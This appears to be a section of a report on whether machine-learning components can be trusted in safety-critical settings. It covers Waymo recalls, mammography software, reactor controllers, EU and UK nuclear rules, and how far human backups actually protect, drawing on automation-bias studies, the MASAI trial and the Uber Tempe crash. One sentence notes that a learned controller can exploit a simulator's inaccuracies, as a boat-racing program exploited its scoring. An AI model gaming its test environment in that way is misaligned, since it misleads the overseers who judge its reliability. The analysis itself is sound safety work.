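In 2025, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated reports that Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin were driving past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Austin's school district documented 19 cases. Waymo recalled its software and reported that it had updated the whole fleet by 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 cars, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The agency wants to know whether the update worked, because most of the incidents happened after 17 November 2025, as Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports.

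Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so the incidents that led to the recall did not affect the company's crash rate. Even if the figures in the tables above are all correct, they do not measure whether the cars stop for school buses.

A fault in shared software can also affect a whole fleet at once, unlike one driver's bad habit. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 3,000 drivers has a 1% chance of habitually ignoring school buses. About 30 of them will do so. Now suppose that 3,000 cars run one program, which has a 1% chance of containing the same fault. Either all of the cars will ignore school buses or none will. The average is 30 in both cases, but the shared program creates a 1% chance that all 3,000 cars will endanger children at the same time.

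A shared program also has an advantage, because one good update can correct every car overnight, which is impossible with 3,000 drivers. But an update that doesn't work leaves the fault in every car. Waymo had to recall its fleet again in May 2026, after cars slowed but didn't stop at flooded roads, and in June, after at least 13 entered closed construction zones on freeways, according to The National Law Review's *New Study Finds Waymo Vehicles Crash Far Less Than Human Drivers*.

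The 19 cases in Austin don't show that Waymo's cars are worse than people around school buses. Human drivers also pass stopped buses, and a comparison would require the number of stopped buses that each group met. A company needs about 3,000 encounters with stopped buses and no failures to claim that its cars fail to stop for at most one in 1,000, and millions of miles on streets without school buses don't count towards that total.

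### Software that reads mammograms

Medical images allow a more controlled comparison because people and software can examine the same pictures. In *Performance of a Breast Cancer Detection AI Algorithm Using the Personal Performance in Mammographic Screening Scheme*, Yan Chen and colleagues (2023) compared 552 human readers with one program working alone, using a test that British specialists take to check their skills. The 120 cases included 70 breasts with cancer.

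| | Human readers, on average | Software, at its developer's setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found | 90% | 84% |
| Breasts without cancer correctly cleared | 76% | 89% |

The software missed more cancers than the average reader but raised fewer false alarms. At a more sensitive setting, it found 91% of the cancers and correctly cleared 77% of the other breasts, almost the same as the average reader. The comparison therefore depends on the sensitivity setting, and a hospital would have to test the one it planned to use.

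Neither difference in cancers found was statistically significant, but that doesn't show the software is as good as the readers. With 70 cancers, a measured rate of 84% is compatible with a true rate from about 74% to 91%. Chen and colleagues said their test was too small to demonstrate equivalence.

The test also contained difficult cases and far more cancers than doctors see in ordinary screening, where fewer than one woman in 100 has the disease, and the readers knew it was a test. The comparison is fair for those images, but a hospital would need a comparison on its own patients before replacing its readers.

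### Learned controllers and reactor crews

A similar comparison for a nuclear plant would have to take place in a simulator. Researchers have trained controllers to operate simulated reactors, but they haven't always compared them with operators. *Comparison of Deep Reinforcement Learning and PID Controllers for Automatic Cold Shutdown Operation* (Lee et al., 2022) compared a controller that had learned by trial and error with conventional automatic controllers, although operators typically carry out cold shutdown. The results help engineers choose between two kinds of automation, but they don't show whether either is more reliable than a crew.

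To compare the controller with licensed crews, both would have to face the same faults in the same simulator, with the same instrument readings and deadlines. The tests should include faults absent from the controller's training, and misleading readings like those in the Halden study. A language model's marks in a written exam on reactor procedures would be no substitute, because they don't show whether it would detect a fault or act in time.

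The controller could be tested on a fault thousands of times, but few crews would be available. At Halden, one crew out of 14 was too slow in the simple version of the fault, so the true failure rate for such crews could be anywhere between about 0.2% and 34%. Even so, a sample this small might be enough for the comparison. If a controller handled the fault 3,000 times without failing, its failure rate would be below about 0.1% at 95% confidence, which is lower than the bottom of the crews' range.

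But that result would apply to the simulator, and researchers would have to check that the simulator was accurate for the faults in question before applying the result to a real reactor. A controller can learn to exploit a simulator's inaccuracies, much as the boat-racing program exploited the scoring. The same inaccuracies may put crews at a disadvantage, because their habits come from real plants.

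### What a passed test allows a company to claim

If a component passes, the company can claim that the component is more reliable than the chosen group of people at that task, in that operating domain, with that version of the software. The evidence strongly supports the claim that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than average drivers on surface streets in five cities. The cars can ask remote staff for help, so the claim covers the cars and staff together.

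It doesn't cover freeways, where the cars drove into the construction zones, or winter in Detroit, where Waymo plans to start a service. It also doesn't strictly cover the newest software, because Waymo combines crashes from every version it has used. Waymo says separating them would leave too few to analyse.

That may be changing as the fleet grows. Waymo drove about 50 million miles between its last two releases of data. Average drivers would have had about 190 injury crashes over that distance. If Waymo left its software unchanged for a few months, it could therefore show whether that version had far fewer injury crashes, but not whether it had far fewer deaths.

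Waymo distinguishes between being safer than people and being safe enough. Before releasing a new version, it uses a safety case to decide whether the version is safe enough, and it treats the crash figures as a check afterwards. A nuclear company couldn't rely on a similar check for a reactor's shutdown system, because the system may have to act only once in ten years.

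## Keeping a person as backup

If a company can't show that a machine-learning component is reliable enough on its own, an obvious precaution is to keep a person who can step in when it fails. Laws and guidance on AI often require or recommend this. Under EHF.2, however, designers should depend on people as little as possible.

### Rules that ask for a person

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design the AI systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions.

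These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include safety components in the supply of electricity, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. British nuclear sites are outside the EU, but some of their suppliers sell there.

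Article 14 conflicts with ONR's expectations most directly over the power to override. ONR doesn't want operators to be able to cancel a safety system's correct action in the first thirty minutes. Suppose a component acts correctly in 999 out of 1,000 demands, and an operator with a veto wrongly cancels one correct action in 100. The vetoes would cause about ten failures per 1,000 demands, while the operator could prevent at most one. An operator who can only add a shutdown that the component has missed can't cause failures this way. Article 14 requires the power to override only where it is appropriate and proportionate, so it may allow ONR's restriction.

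Nuclear regulators have been more cautious about what oversight can achieve. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), ONR and the NRC set out shared principles in *Considerations for developing artificial intelligence systems in nuclear applications* (2024), which they describe as neither requirements nor guidance. In a passage that Adelard quotes, they warn that people may distrust an AI system and second-guess it, or trust it so completely that they stop checking it. In the second case, the person "is no longer an effective backup to the AI system". The regulators suggest conventional software safeguards, better training and alarms that indicate questionable performance.

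In its 2026 report on AI technologies for ONR, Adelard describes three levels of human involvement:

- A human in command tells the system when to act and which tasks to perform.
- A human in the loop mediates all of the system's decisions, or the key ones.
- A human on the loop supervises the system and intervenes when necessary.

(Adelard attributes these levels to the AI Act, but Article 14 doesn't contain them. Similar ones appear in ethics guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission in 2019.)

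Adelard considers a human in the loop the "most realistic case" for nuclear uses of AI, although it warns that this may not suit systems that make rapid decisions. The arrangement depends on operators detecting the AI's errors, and Adelard lists how to help them do this as a subject for future research.

Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), three safety specialists at the Norwegian energy company Equinor, are more critical. In *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk*, they object to "over-reliance on humans/users/operators as the ultimate barrier". They argue that many proposals for managing the risks of AI simply assume that human oversight is feasible. They make this criticism briefly and offer no measurements to support it. They propose keeping the operators but treating both the AI and the people as parts of a larger set of safeguards, in which the engineered ones should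 be as independent of each other as practicable.

The two sets of rules are easier to reconcile if the safety case doesn't rely on the person. If conventional equipment already makes the plant safe enough, an operator who also watches the AI adds no dependence on human action. But if the company needs the operator to make up for weak evidence about the AI, the plant's safety depends on human action, which EHF.2 is meant to minimise.

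### How much protection a backup adds

Suppose a component fails once in 1,000 demands, and the person who should then take over fails once in 100. If the two fail independently, both will fail on one demand in 100,000 (0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001).

This is much too optimistic if the same circumstances defeat both. THERP's formulas for dependence, which SPAR-H also uses, give an idea of the effect. They describe dependence between human tasks, so applying them to a person and a machine is only an illustration. If N is the probability that the person fails when working independently, the probability that the person fails once the component has failed is:

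- low dependence: (1 + 19N) ÷ 20
- moderate dependence: (1 + 6N) ÷ 7
- high dependence: (1 + N) ÷ 2

With N = 0.01, the results are:

| Dependence | Person fails after the component has failed | Both fail | Demands per joint failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 100,000 |
| Low | 0.06 | 0.00006 | 17,000 |
| Moderate | 0.15 | 0.00015 | 6,600 |
| High | 0.51 | 0.00051 | 2,000 |
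| Complete | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

Even low dependence makes the probability of joint failure about six times the product of the separate failure probabilities. With high dependence, the backup only halves the number of failures.

Making the person more reliable helps little. If dependence is high, better training that reduces N from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the joint failure rate by less than 1%. Reducing dependence from high to low, with the same person, lowers it by nearly 90%. By these formulas, even someone who never made an independent mistake would fail to rescue the plant one time in 20 under low dependence and half the time under high dependence.

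### Why the person and the machine fail together

The simplest reason is that both rely on the same information. If an operator sees only a screen showing the component's "no leak" reading, the operator will miss every leak that the component fails to detect. The operator's detection then depends completely on the component's, however alert the operator is.

A person who looks at the scene separately may still struggle in the same conditions as the component. Suppose 1% of leaks happen in thick smoke. In smoke, the component misses one leak in 20 and the operator misses half. Otherwise, the component misses one in 2,000 and the operator one in 200. Overall, the component misses about one leak in 1,000 and the operator about one in 100, as in the first example. But about one leak in 4,000 is missed by both, which is 25 times as many as multiplying their overall miss rates would give. The rate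 is higher because nearly all their joint failures occur in smoke, even though neither influences the other.

People can also become dependent on a system because they trust it. Adelard explains that they may assume it works equally well on all inputs, or that it has taken account of everything they know. They may have learned to trust it on easy cases, or before conditions changed. A company may also install AI so that it can employ less skilled staff, who are less able to recognise the AI's mistakes. Adelard thinks operators should be able to do the job themselves, at least with conventional tools, if they are to take responsibility for the AI's output. The colonoscopy study suggests that this ability may fade.

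An operator can see that an impossible temperature reading is wrong, but a wrong reading that is plausible looks just like a correct one. Adelard notes that some failures have no symptoms an operator could observe, and that current AI systems can't meaningfully explain why they produced a particular output.

Boredom makes rare failures harder to notice. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They were volunteers at a screen, so the figures don't apply directly to trained operators, but they show that rarity alone can make people miss things they would otherwise find.

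Finally, a component may hand over to the operator too late. An operator who, given half an hour, would solve a problem 99 times out of 100 may be useless with five seconds' warning.

### Experiments with people and AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analysed 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39).

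The result depended on who was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, combining them improved on the people's results. Where the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. Two of the experiments illustrate the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

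People who were good at identifying birds could probably also tell when to accept the AI's answer. When the task was spotting fake reviews, people were barely better than chance and couldn't tell when to accept the AI's answer, so they sometimes replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

This weakens the case for keeping a person as backup. A company that replaces its operators because the AI is better at the job is in the situation where human intervention is most likely to make the results worse. But in most of these experiments, people made every decision with the AI's help, so the results are weaker evidence about an operator who acts only when an independent alarm sounds.

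Experiments on automation bias come closer to measuring dependence. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into standard categories of cancer risk. The radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main test wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
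| --- | --- | --- |
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

The most experienced radiologists made mistakes on 18% of images when the suggestion was right and 54% when it was wrong. If 18% were their independent error rate, THERP's formula for high dependence would give an error rate of 59% after a wrong suggestion, close to the observed 54%. However, the right suggestions probably helped the radiologists, so their independent error rate may have been higher than 18% and the dependence lower. Choosing between the categories requires fine judgement, so these error rates don't mean that radiologists would overlook half of all cancers.

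Teaching people about AI doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. Half of the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The doctors who received the flawed advice still did fairly well, but they might have done better with no advice at all.

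### A combination that worked

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a different way of combining people and software. Researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to one of two kinds of breast cancer screening. In the usual kind, two radiologists read every woman's X-rays. In the other, software gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists then read the examinations with the highest scores, and one radiologist read the rest.

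Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study*.

| | With software | Two radiologists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
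| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists also had 44% fewer readings to do. The number of cancers that appeared between screenings matters because screening may have missed some of them. This number was 12% lower with the software, but the 95% interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore showed that the new arrangement was not much worse by this measure, but did not show that it was better.

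The arrangement avoided several causes of dependence. A radiologist still read every examination, so nobody sat waiting for a rare failure. Radiologists could take their time and call a woman back for more tests if they were unsure. The software also directed the second reading to the women most likely to need it. The trial compared complete ways of working, as a safety case should, but it doesn't show how often the radiologists caught the software's mistakes or how well the software would have done alone.

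### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. A safety operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system made a mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

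| Seconds before the impact | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg but doesn't recognise her as a pedestrian |
| 1.2 | It recognises that a collision is imminent, and a programmed one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | The delay ends and an alarm sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking so that it wouldn't brake hard for false alarms, and relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies. It had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's own system was driving. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the crash, too late for anyone to respond, so the operator could have helped only by watching the road throughout.

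The operator had spent about a third of the drive looking down, and investigators concluded that she was watching her phone. They found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. They blamed her inattention but also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

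Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment. Adelard warns that companies often include a person as a "liability sink", who takes the blame for problems that are hard to detect or explain, and this kind of backup may protect the company without making anyone on the road safer.

The death shows that Uber had no good reason to assume its operator would succeed, since people are bad at watching for rare events and the alarm came too late to help. A single case doesn't show how often safety operators fail.

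### Choosing an arrangement

The best way to divide a job between a person and an AI depends on how much time there is, whether anyone can see that the AI has failed, and whether the plant has a safe state.

| Arrangement | Time available | Visibility of the AI's failures | If there is no safe state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full automation | Can work within seconds | Other equipment has to detect or limit failures | The AI has to keep working, so it needs very strong evidence |
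| AI with human backup | Must be long enough to notice, understand and act | A separate source of information has to reveal failures | The person has to run the process by hand |
| Human with AI advice | Must be long enough to check the advice | The person has to be able to judge the answer | The person is already in control |
| Human alone | Must be long enough for the whole job | There is no AI to fail, but people's own mistakes can go unnoticed | The person is already in control |

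When a job must be done within seconds, neither a human backup nor a person advised by AI is any use. If a company can't show that the AI is reliable enough for such a job, it needs to use conventional equipment instead, or add a conventional limit or monitor that keeps the AI's failures harmless.

When there is more time, having a person make each decision with AI advice often has an advantage over keeping them as a backup, because they stay in practice. But the experiments on automation bias show that people may follow bad advice. Recording their own judgement before they see the AI's may help, although this takes longer.

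A human backup makes most sense when the AI's failures are obvious, develop slowly and end safely if somebody presses a stop button. A robot that sorts waste in a closed room is a good example.

### When a safety case can count on the person

According to Adelard, supervision works only if the operator can recognise the need to intervene and then successfully bring the system to a safe state. A company that wants credit for a human backup should therefore be able to show that:

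- the operator has information that doesn't come from the AI
- there is enough time to notice the failure, diagnose it and act
- the controls still work after the AI has failed
- the operator has practised taking over from this AI, including when its output looks plausible

If the first three conditions aren't all met, the backup should get no credit. ONR's thirty-minute rule also normally excludes credit in design basis analysis for anything the operator does in the first half hour.

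Suppose an AI system watches a steam pipe and closes a valve when the pipe leaks. If the operator's only information is the AI's report, the company should assume that the operator always fails when the AI does. If a separate pressure gauge sounds an alarm and there is an hour to act, the company could reasonably claim that the operator prevents nine failures out of ten. The process industries allow the same factor of 10 for an operator's response to an alarm when they lack the strongest evidence. In THERP, a one-in-ten chance that the operator fails when the AI does falls between low and moderate dependence.

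The company could support that claim by making the AI fail in a simulator. To show with 95% confidence that operators miss no more than one failure in ten, it would need 29 successful recoveries in a row. The tests should include realistic, unannounced failures during long periods of normal running, because operators who know that the AI is about to fail will do better than those who have seen it work perfectly for years.

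A backup also can't turn a poorly understood component into a strong safety system. Without a robust justification, ONR generally won't accept a claimed failure probability below about 0.3 for a computer-based system. If an operator prevents nine out of ten of those failures, the combined probability falls to 0.03, or about one failure in 33 demands. But on paper, the operator would have to step in on three demands out of ten. The company would be relying on the person more than on the component, which is hard to reconcile with EHF.2.

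Conventional equipment may be a better backup than a person. In its policy on AI, ONR (2024) expects companies to apply familiar precautions, including an independent system. If conventional measures already control the risk effectively, the company only has to show that the AI's failure couldn't make the plant less safe. ONR said at the time that nobody in Britain's civil nuclear industry was using AI for critical safety functions.

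### What ONR's sandbox found

ONR has since used a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and companies discuss realistic proposals before anyone puts them into use, to examine the human role. The project lasted seven months and covered inspecting welds and sorting or characterising nuclear waste. All the AI components were trained on labelled examples and then left fixed. ONR published its findings in *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) and noted that they aren't a formal regulatory position.

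The participants found no fundamental reason the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation, although each would still need a detailed safety argument. They expected AI to support specialists, not replace them. People would still have to choose the training data, validate the system, monitor it and sometimes override it. ONR wants people and AI to have clearly defined roles and limits on what each can decide. It also names fatigue, lapses of attention and urgent handovers as problems for human oversight. It says companies should consider whether staff will keep their skills, especially when people make the final decision or have to act because the AI is unavailable.

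The proposals use the word "oversight" broadly. In the weld proposal, AI would examine X-ray images and clear those without unacceptable defects. A qualified radiographer would review every image with a defect that needed action, but only a sample of the cleared ones. The target was to detect 90% of defects that needed action, with 95% confidence, the current industry standard.

The radiographer would therefore be a good check on false alarms but a weak one on missed defects. Suppose 100 welds out of 10,000 have serious defects, the AI misses ten of them, and the radiographer looks at 5% of the images it clears. There is a 40% chance that this sample contains at least one of the ten. If the AI deteriorated and missed 50, that chance would rise to 92%. Sampling can reveal that the system has become much worse, but it can't be relied on to catch a particular bad weld. The developers had left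 images of sound welds out of the training and test sets, so their tests couldn't measure how many false alarms the radiographer would have to review.

One of the waste proposals used a physical check instead. AI would pick out certain items by sight, which people do now, and a separate detector without AI would measure the items' gamma radiation. The existing process, which combines careful human inspection with gamma checks, sends no waste to the wrong place, while the AI's detection performance was only about 80%. The same things are unlikely to cause errors in both a camera and a gamma detector, so the two should fail fairly independently. But if the detector measures only the items the AI picks out, it can't find the ones the AI misses.

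In another waste proposal, AI would estimate how runny a sludge is from video of falling drops, and qualified staff would decide how far to fill the storage container. The preliminary target was for the AI to be right about at least two out of every three drops. How much protection the staff provide would depend on what else they know about the sludge.

ONR suggests that companies start with strict controls and relax them if early operation shows they are unnecessarily burdensome. This could work well for sorting waste, where staff can check thousands of items and count the mistakes, but not for a reactor's shutdown system, which rarely has to operate.
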